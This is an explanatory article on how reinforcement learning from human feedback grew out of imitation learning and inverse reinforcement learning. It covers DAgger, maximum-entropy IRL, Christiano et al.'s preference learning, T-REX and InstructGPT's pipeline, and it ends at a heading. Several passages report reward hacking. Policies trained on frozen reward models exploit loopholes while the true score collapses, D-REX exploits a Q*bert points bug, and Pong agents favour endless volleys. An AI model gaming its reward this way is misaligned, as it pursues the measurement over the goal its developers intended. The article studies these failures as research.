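# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the successor to imitation and inverse reinforcement learning

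## Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning system on people's judgments of its behaviour. People look at samples of that behaviour and say which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and further training moves the system towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Chatbot developers use RLHF to turn a network that continues any text into one that answers questions helpfully.

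RLHF grew out of two older methods that learn from a person doing the task. Imitation learning trains a machine to copy the person's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the person's goal from those actions, then trains the machine to pursue that goal. Researchers developed both methods largely on cars, robots and video games, and most of RLHF's vocabulary comes from that work.

### The vocabulary, with driving as the example

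In motorway driving, the state is the situation at a given moment, such as the car's lane, its speed and the positions of the other cars. The action is what the driver does next, such as holding the lane or steering left. A policy is a rule that says how likely a driver, human or machine, is to take each action in each state. In current systems, the rule is usually a neural network. Following a policy from some starting point produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that makes up one drive. The horizon is the number of steps in the trajectory. The same action in the same state can have different results because the driver does not control the other cars.

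A reward function assigns a number to behaviour. For motorway driving, it might subtract a large amount for a collision and add a little for every second in the right-hand lane. Reinforcement learning methods search, mostly by trial and error, for a policy whose total reward is as high as possible. Some researchers use costs instead, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

A language model fits the same scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the network's set of probabilities over next tokens. A finished response is a trajectory. The scheme is simpler here than in driving in one respect, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, with no traffic to affect the result. The idea predates today's language models. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret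 Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) treated reading handwritten words as a degenerate case of imitation learning, in which the program guesses one letter at a time and uses each guess as input for the next.

### Behavioural cloning and its main fault

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. For example, someone records an expert driving and stores each state with the action the expert took in it. A network then learns to predict the action from the state, just as an image classifier learns to predict an animal's name from a photograph. This requires no hand-written reward function and no trial and error on the road. Fine-tuning a language model on responses that people wrote is the same procedure applied to text.

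The weakness of learning from recorded driving is that a competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost nothing about what to do with two wheels on the verge. When the copy makes a small error, it drifts into a state that is less like those in the recordings, so another error becomes more likely and the drift grows.

Ross and colleagues give the standard bound on the damage. Suppose the copy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε, measured on states the expert visits, and the drive lasts T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Then the copy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. This is because the copy has at most an ε chance of making its first mistake at each of the T steps, and one mistake can raise the cost of every remaining step, of which there are at most T.

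With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound T²ε is 100. This is already the highest possible loss for a 100-step drive, so the bound rules nothing out. A copy that agrees with the expert 99 times in 100 may still fail completely. Over 10 steps, the bound for the same copy is 1.

A bound does not show what usually happens, but Ross and colleagues note that mistakes do grow quadratically in some problems. They cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen that resembles how language models work. A program learns to predict the next item in a sequence while always seeing the correct previous item, but must later run on its own previous predictions. For an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one if mistakes did not spread.

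Ross and colleagues also saw this effect in a kart-racing game. A human player steered around a floating track that karts could fall off, and a simple controller learned to steer from the game's images. More demonstration laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped from a good distance away, so the data had no examples of what to do right next to one.

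### DAgger: labelling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Training starts with ordinary cloning. Then the copy drives, and the system records the states it gets into. The expert labels each of these states with the right action, the network trains again on the old and new pairs together, and the cycle repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, saying what it should have done. In the kart game, with one lap of new data per round, the controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

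Ignoring a constant, DAgger's bound is uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states the learner itself visits and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When u is 1, the bound for the earlier example is 1 × 100 × 0.01, or about 1, compared with 100 for cloning.

This result depends heavily on the size of u. On an open road, an expert can correct a slight swerve within seconds, so u is small. On a cliff road, where the driver may not recover from one wrong turn, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning. The kart game was an easy test in this respect because it puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track.

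How much DAgger helps also depends on how much of the state the learner has produced itself. On the handwriting task, a program that read each letter separately got 82% of the characters right. Training on correct previous letters raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues observe that the policy influences only a small part of the input in this task, the previous letter. By contrast, a few hundred tokens into a response, most of a language model's input may be its own output.

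More recent theory is more favourable to cloning than the T²ε bound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses how many demonstrations cloning needs as the horizon grows, using the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the expert's action. Language models are trained with this loss. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and one network with shared parameters handles every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the horizon. Under those conditions, querying the expert as DAgger does cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range however long the task is, the number needed does not depend on the horizon.

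These results assume that the network can represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues also show that when an expert varies their actions, as any writer does, and every step carries its own reward, quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although a condition similar to a small u removes it. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copies worse relative to the expert. Their language experiments mostly agreed, though they call those results more nuanced. They still think that cloning is likely unstable in practice and that interactive methods likely help, and they say existing theory fails to explain why because its assumptions are too coarse. It seems fair to treat T²ε as what a given error rate can lead to, not as a prediction for every cloned policy.

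### Inverse reinforcement learning

Behavioural cloning copies a driver's actions without learning the reasons for them. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a car could not just retrace an expert's path down a motorway, because the traffic is different each time. The things the driver cares about do carry over from one drive to the next.

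A driver weighs following distance against speed, prefers some lanes to others, avoids changing lanes too often and keeps well away from pedestrians. A reward function for driving needs an exact weight for each of these preferences. Abbeel and Ng say that they can drive competently but do not believe they could specify such a function with confidence. They report that, in practice, engineers often adjusted the weights by hand until the behaviour looked right. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to obtain the weights from demonstrations.

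Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that an expert's behaviour is optimal and work out the set of all reward functions that would make it so. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state, no other action would lead to a higher total reward than the one the expert takes. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is zero everywhere, so an algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them. Two of their three algorithms also assume that the expert's entire policy is known, which is rarely true when the expert is a person.

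Ng and Russell argue for looking for a reward because they consider the reward function, as opposed to the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Abbeel and Ng repeat the claim and describe it as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning, which is fair, since nobody has proved it in general. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) make the weaker claim that the reward is often much more succinct than the policy, especially in tasks that involve planning.

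One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments shows how a reward function can be much simpler than a policy. They built grid worlds of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. A policy for such a world must specify a move for each of 16,384 squares, while the reward function needs only 64 numbers, most of them zero. Their IRL method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the methods that copied actions needed. The grid suited the method because they built the reward from the same 64 regions that they gave the learner as features, and nobody has a comparable list of features for a good essay.

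**Matching feature expectations.** The method describes each state with a list of features, numbers between 0 and 1 that record, for example, whether the car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit another car. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w. They define a policy's feature expectations, μ, as the average total of each feature over a drive, with later steps counting somewhat less. The policy's expected total reward is then w·μ, the weighted sum of these totals.

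It follows that two policies with nearly the same feature expectations earn nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are (within a limit on their overall size). A learner that matches the expert's μ will do about as well as the expert on the expert's own reward function, without anyone having to know what that function is. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Average the features over the demonstrations to estimate the expert's μ. Pick an arbitrary first policy and compute its μ.
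2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest possible margin. These weights are the current guess at the reward.
3. If the margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the guessed reward, compute its μ, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the second step as training a classifier to distinguish the expert from the learner's attempts so far. The learner then looks for a policy that the classifier will mistake for the expert's. Abbeel and Ng stress that the final weights need not be the expert's true ones, and their guarantee covers only performance.

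They tried the algorithm in a driving simulator with five styles of driving, some of them deliberately dangerous. One of them drove for two minutes in each style, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds. In the "nice" style, which avoids collisions and prefers the right-hand lane, the demonstrator's figure for that lane was 0.598 and the learned policy's was 0.604. The learned weight on collisions was negative. In the "nasty" style, which aims to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was strongly positive, and the learned policy crashed slightly more often than the demonstrator. The evidence is qualitative because there was no true reward to score against, and a person chose the final policy from each run by inspection. It does show that the method learns whatever the demonstrator is doing, good or bad.

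**Maximum entropy.** Matching features leaves a gap, because many different policies can produce the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, close it with a principle from statistics. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that adds no preferences beyond what the features require. That distribution has a simple form:

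P(trajectory) = exp(R(trajectory)) / Z

R is the total reward of the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. How likely one trajectory is relative to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. A trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one with three more units is about 20 times as likely.

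The formula also describes demonstrators more realistically than Ng and Russell's assumption of optimal behaviour. It treats a poor route as improbable, whereas under their assumption a poor route is impossible and one bad turn can rule out the true reward. Ziebart and colleagues fit the model by finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. The weight on motorway goes up if the expert's routes contain more motorway than the model currently predicts, and down if they contain less. The fit is complete when the model matches the expert's feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method.

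Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled a road network of over 300,000 segments and predicted each driver's route from its start and end points. The maximum-entropy model's top prediction shared 78.8% of its distance with the route actually taken, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route and 75.3% and 77.3% for two other IRL models. The gain over the better of those two models is modest, but they report that it is statistically significant.

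The best competing model assigned probabilities one turn at a time. Suppose three routes of equal reward lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The turn-by-turn model gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others, only because of where the roads fork.

The formula is exact when each action has only one possible result, as on a road map. When results depend partly on chance, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. By 2022, a later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, was the most popular formulation of IRL (Gleave and Toyer, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The original formula is exact for a language model, because once a token is chosen, adding it to the text involves no chance.

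**Generative adversarial imitation learning.** Both algorithms require a lot of computation because the learner must solve the whole task again each time the reward estimate changes. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) learns a policy without learning a reward first. It proves that running IRL and then reinforcement learning on the resulting reward amounts to finding a policy that visits states and takes actions about as often as the expert does, or exactly as often if the reward function is unrestricted. The method therefore trains the policy to match the expert directly. A classifier learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the learner's, while the policy learns to produce behavior that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes out this objective in full. Ho and Ermon report that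 the method beat competing methods by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks. Unlike cloning, it needs practice in the environment, but it does not need the expert to answer questions during training.

### What both approaches require

Cloning, DAgger and every form of IRL above need an expert who can already do the task. The expert can be a program. In the *Super Mario Bros.* test it was a planner with full access to the game's internal state, and Foster and colleagues used policies already trained by reinforcement learning. Such substitutes exist only where a program can do the task or someone can write down a reward, and in those cases there is less need to learn from people. For other tasks, a person has to supply the demonstrations. With DAgger, the expert must also know the right action in situations that no expert would have got into.

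The guarantees are also relative to the expert's performance. Ross and colleagues bound how much worse than the expert a policy can be, and Abbeel and Ng guarantee performance close to the expert's. In principle, a machine using IRL could pursue an inferred goal better than the person who revealed it, but that person still has to perform the task well enough to reveal the goal.

In RLHF, people judge the machine's behaviour, and researchers have different views of how this relates to learning from demonstrations. One view is that judging replaces demonstrating, because people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. Another is that RLHF continues inverse reinforcement learning, with comparisons replacing demonstrations as evidence about a hidden reward. A third is that the reward model is an unnecessary step, because the same comparisons can train the policy directly.

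## The view that people should judge behaviour rather than demonstrate it

Some tasks are easier to judge than to do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Nobody can use their own body to show such a robot how to walk, and steering each joint by hand is hardly easier, but anyone can see whether the robot is moving forward or has fallen over. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask people to judge the machine's attempts rather than demonstrate the task.

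Learning from human judgments is arguably a real successor to imitation because the teacher no longer has to be able to do the task. Non-experts can teach, and the learner can surpass them. Cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, including mistakes, whereas training on judgments steers it towards whatever the judge would rate highest. A machine with faster reactions or finer control may get closer to that behaviour than the judge could.

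Judgments can also express wishes that behaviour does not reveal. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. IRL applied to those people's driving would recover the bolder style, but a passenger who compares two of the car's drives can choose the more timid one.

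Judging keeps DAgger's main advantage, because people look at situations the learner itself has got into. It also asks less of them, since they only have to say which of two attempts went better rather than supply the right action, as DAgger requires.

But each judgment carries little information. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note, while a demonstration shows an action at every step. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. The usefulness of judgments therefore depends largely on whether a machine can learn a hard task from so little information.

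### TAMER and the first comparison methods

In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. A person watches the machine and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. As Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, TAMER assumes that the trainer has an internal reward function that gives each action in each state a value of −1, 0 or +1. A model learns to predict that value, and the machine takes the action with the highest predicted value. The machine does not look ahead, so the trainer's signal must account for an action's later consequences.

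An agent trained with Deep TAMER, a later version of TAMER that uses a deep neural network, outperformed its human trainers at the same task. This supports the claim that a learner can surpass its teacher.

Approval given while the learner acts is hard to interpret, though. Trainers tend to praise an action less as the learner improves, which a fixed reward function cannot represent. The COACH method instead treats feedback as a measure of how much better the action was than the learner's current behaviour. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated feedback, such methods' success in settling on a good policy depended critically on whether the feedback matched the method's assumption about it. Some of these methods also learn only while a person is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues consider this infeasible for Atari games, which take thousands of hours of play to learn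 well.

Other researchers learned from comparisons between stretches of behaviour. In 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used short trajectories and had a program make the comparisons in their experiments. They assumed that the reward measured closeness to some unknown target policy. In papers from 2012 and 2014, Riad Akrour and colleagues learned a reward from comparisons and then optimised it, broadly as the 2017 work later did. Their tasks were small, and their reward was a weighted sum of hand-written features, like Abbeel and Ng's.

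Akrour's labellers compared whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times the human effort.

### How the 2017 algorithm works

Reinforcement learning on a hard task can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could realistically watch. The 2017 algorithm therefore uses its reward model to score the behaviour people don't see. In the experiments, people judged less than 1% of the machine's behaviour.

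Three processes run side by side, without waiting for one another:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person picks the better of the two, calls a tie or answers "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the person could not judge.

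Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length based on how long labellers took to judge the clips. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but with longer ones the judging time rose roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from a comparison, the reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into a prediction of the person's choice. Christiano and colleagues use a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

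P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip's steps. The formula has the same exponential form as Ziebart and colleagues' model of demonstrations, with two clips in place of all possible trajectories. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

If the totals are 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1 is 20.1 / 22.8, or 0.88. Totals of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore don't determine the reward's zero point. Before training the policy, the algorithm shifts and rescales the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

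People sometimes press the wrong key or stop paying attention, even when the answer is obvious. The algorithm allows for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random. In the example, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05, or 0.84. No prediction can go above 0.95 or below 0.05.

The training loss is the cross-entropy, which for a clear choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.17 if the person prefers clip 1 and about 1.85 if they prefer clip 2. In the second case, training lowers the total for clip 1 and raises the total for clip 2. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two totals are equal.

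The allowance for random answers also limits the damage from one careless click. No single choice can add more than about 3 to the loss, whereas without the allowance, a choice that goes against a predicted difference of 20 would add about 20.

Under this model, the size of a difference in reward affects only how consistently people choose the better clip. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a labeller who never makes mistakes gives the same label whether the two clips are worth 10 and 11 points or 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if other pairs happen to link the values in between.

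The 2017 algorithm trains several reward models, three in most experiments, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. It puts their outputs on a common scale and averages them. A person's answer about a pair should be informative if the models' predictions differ, so the algorithm draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows people those on which the predictions vary most.

Choosing pairs by disagreement did worse in some tasks than choosing them at random. Ibarz and colleagues later went back to random choice because using disagreement brought no improvement.

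### Results on robots and Atari games

Most of the 2017 tests used tasks that already have a score. Christiano and colleagues hid the score from the learner and used it afterwards to measure success. They removed less obvious clues as well. For example, an episode no longer ended when a robot fell over, because the ending would reveal that falling is bad. They also ran the algorithm with a simulated labeller, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true score.

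"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the method on eight tasks in a physics simulator, most of which involved making a simulated body move or balance. With 700 comparisons, the learned reward worked nearly as well as the true reward on all eight, though training was less stable. On most tasks, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated labels. They were more efficient on the ant robot, apparently because the instructions told labellers to prefer an upright robot, which helped it learn.

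With 1,400 simulated labels, the algorithm did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success, so the learner gets useful signals earlier.

The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were mixed. Training on simulated labels matched or came close to training on the true score in *BeamRider* and *Pong*. It came close more slowly in *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*, and never matched it in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. Human labels mostly did as well as simulated ones or slightly worse.

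In the racing game *Enduro*, a policy trained on human labels outperformed one trained on the true score. Random play rarely overtakes another car, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In *Q\*bert*, the policy trained on human labels failed to get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. If so, the method failed where people could not easily recognise good play, an ability the approach relies on.

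They also taught three behaviours that have no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in *Enduro* learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

The human labour was cheap. Providing 5,000 labels for an Atari game took roughly five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

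These experiments show that a few hours of judgments can be enough to train a policy on some hard tasks. They are weaker evidence that this works reliably with ordinary labellers. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the results with simulated feedback average three or five runs. One researcher labelled two of the eight robot tasks, and the researchers supplied all the labels for the three new behaviours.

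The contractors who labelled the other tasks received written instructions that nearly stated the reward. For the ant, they had to prefer an upright robot and, if both were upright, the one moving faster to the right. A programmer could write that rule directly, so these tasks mainly test whether comparisons can convey a known goal. The backflip is a better test of teaching by recognition because it is unclear how to write a reward function for it. However, the only evidence of success is that people judged the videos to show backflips.

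### Why the judgments have to continue

The algorithm normally collects comparisons throughout training. Christiano and colleagues used simulated labels to test what happens when all the comparisons are collected at the start. In *Pong*, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

A reward model trained on early clips has a problem similar to the main fault of behavioural cloning. The clips come from a poor policy, so the reward model can be badly wrong about the play that a better policy reaches later. New human comparisons of the current policy's clips correct the reward model, much as new labels correct the policy in DAgger.

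Ibarz and colleagues found the same weakness by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new policies on them from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the policies had found loopholes in the frozen reward. When labelling continued during training, the labeller could mark down such behaviour once it became common, and the researchers saw no persistent exploitation. People who judge behaviour therefore have to keep doing so during training, whereas demonstrators can finish before it starts.

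### Whether the learner surpasses the teacher

Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations and comparisons in nine Atari games. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each. The policy first learned to copy this play, then trained on a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons between clips of its own play. An extra term in the training loss favoured the demonstrator's actions throughout. In some runs, the system also generated comparisons automatically by ranking demonstration clips above clips of the early policy.

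The table shows results from runs that used simulated labels and these automatic comparisons. The last column gives the same learning algorithm's scores when it trained on the game's true score.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Demonstrator's best | Agent trained on learned reward | Agent trained on true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beamrider* | 16,204 | 19,844 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| *Breakout* | 38 | 79 | 85 | 310 |
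| *Enduro* | 641 | 803 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| *Hero* | 71,023 | 99,320 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 33,220 | 34,900 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| *Pong* | −8 | 0 | 19 | 11 |
| *Private Eye* | 72,415 | 74,456 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| *Q\*bert* | 89,210 | 99,450 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| *Seaquest* | 74,374 | 101,120 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent clearly beat the demonstrator in *Enduro* and *Pong*, and it narrowly beat the best demonstration in *Breakout*. The demonstrator was weak at all three games. In the other six games, the agent scored below the demonstrator's average, often by a large factor.

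In five of those six games, the same algorithm also failed to reach the demonstrator's average when it trained on the true score, even though it then received a reward at every step, so the comparisons were usually not the main obstacle. *Hero* was the only game where the agent beat the demonstrator with the true score but not with the learned reward. Training on people's judgements can produce an agent that outperforms the demonstrator only if the reinforcement learning algorithm is good enough.

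Demonstrations were still necessary in games that are hard to explore. With comparisons alone, the agent made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* or *Private Eye*. If the policy never finds anything useful to do, the labeller sees no clips worth preferring. In *Q\*bert*, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly.

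Combining comparisons with demonstrations beat pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games, with *Private Eye* the clear exception. In *Enduro*, where the demonstrator played poorly, the demonstrations hurt performance.

When people replaced the simulated labeller, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. People mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which matters little in most games. They also judged by standards other than the score. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive. Because Ibarz and colleagues measure success by the game's points, even a consistent labeller lowers the result if they have a different aim.

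### Learning from poor demonstrations

A learner has more room to surpass its teacher when the demonstrations are poor. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) argues that ordinary IRL misses this opportunity because it looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator appear nearly optimal. The paper's method, T-REX, instead looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

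Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. A reward model is then trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of shorter clips from these demonstrations, and reinforcement learning optimises the learned reward without further labels. Any pair in which one clip is clearly preferred also rules out the all-zero reward function, which ordinary IRL allows.

With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In *Breakout* it scored 221, while the best demonstration scored 32. The exception was *Hero*, where it scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. The demonstrations came from partly trained agents and were ranked by their true scores, and the figures are the best of three runs.

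Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with human demonstrations and human judgments. Trained on novices' games ranked by score, T-REX beat the best of those games in *Q\*bert*, *Space Invaders* and *Video Pinball*, but not in *Ms Pacman* or *Montezuma's Revenge*. In another test, online workers compared videos of the machine-made demonstrations. Their majority judgments agreed with the true scores on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. So fairly unreliable judgments can sometimes train a learner to outperform every demonstration the judges saw.

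A follow-up method, D-REX, needs no human ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, clone a policy from the demonstrations and then make it take random actions more and more often. They assume that more randomness means worse performance, so they rank the resulting behaviour by how much randomness was added and run T-REX on that ranking. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting only the best of three runs.

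This result complicates the argument for judging, because the learner surpassed its demonstrator without anyone comparing behaviours. Human judgments are therefore only one way to exceed the demonstrator's performance. The learner needs evidence about which behaviour is worse, and here that evidence came from an assumption about noise.

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees the learner will beat the demonstrator:

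best possible total reward − demonstrator's total reward > m + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here m measures how far the learned policy's feature expectations are from those of the best policy, ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of each later step. Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step earns between 0 and 1, so the highest possible total is 100. If m is zero and ε is 0.01, the condition holds only when the demonstrator falls more than 2 points short of the best policy. If ε is 0.1, the shortfall must exceed 20 points. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may outperform the demonstrator without meeting it, but it shows why a learner needs a more accurate reward to outperform a better demonstrator.

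High scores do not always mean these methods learned the intended goal. D-REX scored over 22,000 in *Q\*bert*, compared with 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that gives nearly infinite points. T-REX also found a repeatable trick in that game, where its learned reward was a poor guide to the true score. In *Pong*, T-REX's reward model came to favour long games with no significant win or loss, much like the endless volleys in the 2017 experiment.

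*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a method for learning from demonstrators of varying skill, also objects that T-REX needs experts to supply rankings and that D-REX's assumption about noise may fail in more complex tasks. It adds that both methods optimise a fixed reward, so the policy can reach states that were absent from the demonstrations and where nobody has checked the reward model.

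### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

Later work on robots treats the two kinds of data as complementary. Bıyık and colleagues describe a method called DemPref, which uses demonstrations to form a rough estimate of what a person wants and then refines it using that person's choices between trajectories. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keeps a probability for each possible set of weights. Demonstrations set the initial probabilities, and each choice updates them.

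Under one model of how people demonstrate, showing the robot demonstrations before it asks questions provably yields at least as much information as asking the questions first. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it comes, but the robot can choose better questions if it has already seen one.

DemPref also accounts for how hard a question is for the person to answer. A robot unsure of how fast to merge into traffic might ask whether someone prefers 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which nobody could answer reliably. One established method is to choose pairs of trajectories for which either answer is equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues show that, by this standard, no question is better than a choice between two identical trajectories. Their own rule subtracts the person's expected uncertainty when answering from the robot's uncertainty about what the answer will be. It therefore favours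 questions that are hard for the robot to predict and easy for the person to answer. The robot stops asking when even the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify asking it.

"Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences" introduces DemPref, which learns first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. The paper reports that in simulations and two user studies with a robot arm, DemPref learned reward functions more efficiently than the alternatives, including methods that used only one kind of data, and that users preferred it. DemPref needs hand-written features, which limits how far this result applies to tasks such as writing. Ibarz and colleagues worked without such features and also found that combining demonstrations and comparisons beat using either alone in most games. Developers of language models follow the same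 order as DemPref, fine-tuning on written responses before training on comparisons.

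## The reward model in language-model training

Language-model developers start with written responses because a newly pretrained model only continues text. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, OpenAI's GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) chose this example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to show what their training changed. The resulting model, InstructGPT, wrote the story.

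Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe InstructGPT's three stages as the typical pipeline for modern language models:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** Labellers write responses to prompts, the questions and instructions that users type. The pretrained model learns to predict these responses token by token, which is behavioural cloning.
2. **Reward modelling.** The fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt, and labellers rank them. The reward model learns to predict the rankings.
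3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model responds to more prompts. The reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The table shows the training data for each stage of InstructGPT. Some prompts came from labellers and the rest from OpenAI's customers.

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers supplied for each prompt |
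|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response |
| Reward modelling | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Imitation still matters after the first stage. Reinforcement learning starts from the cloned model, which also generated most of the responses that labellers ranked and provided the starting weights for the reward model. During reinforcement learning, the cloned model is the reference policy, and a penalty discourages the system from moving away from it. Ouyang and colleagues also use demonstrations to set the zero point of the reward scale, shifting the rewards so that the labellers' own responses average zero.

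Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model in the imitation stage, to choose the final version of the cloned model. After one pass through the demonstrations, the model began to get worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is usually a sign to stop training. But further passes kept improving its reward-model scores and its ratings from people, so they trained it for 16 passes.

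### Turning a language model into a reward model

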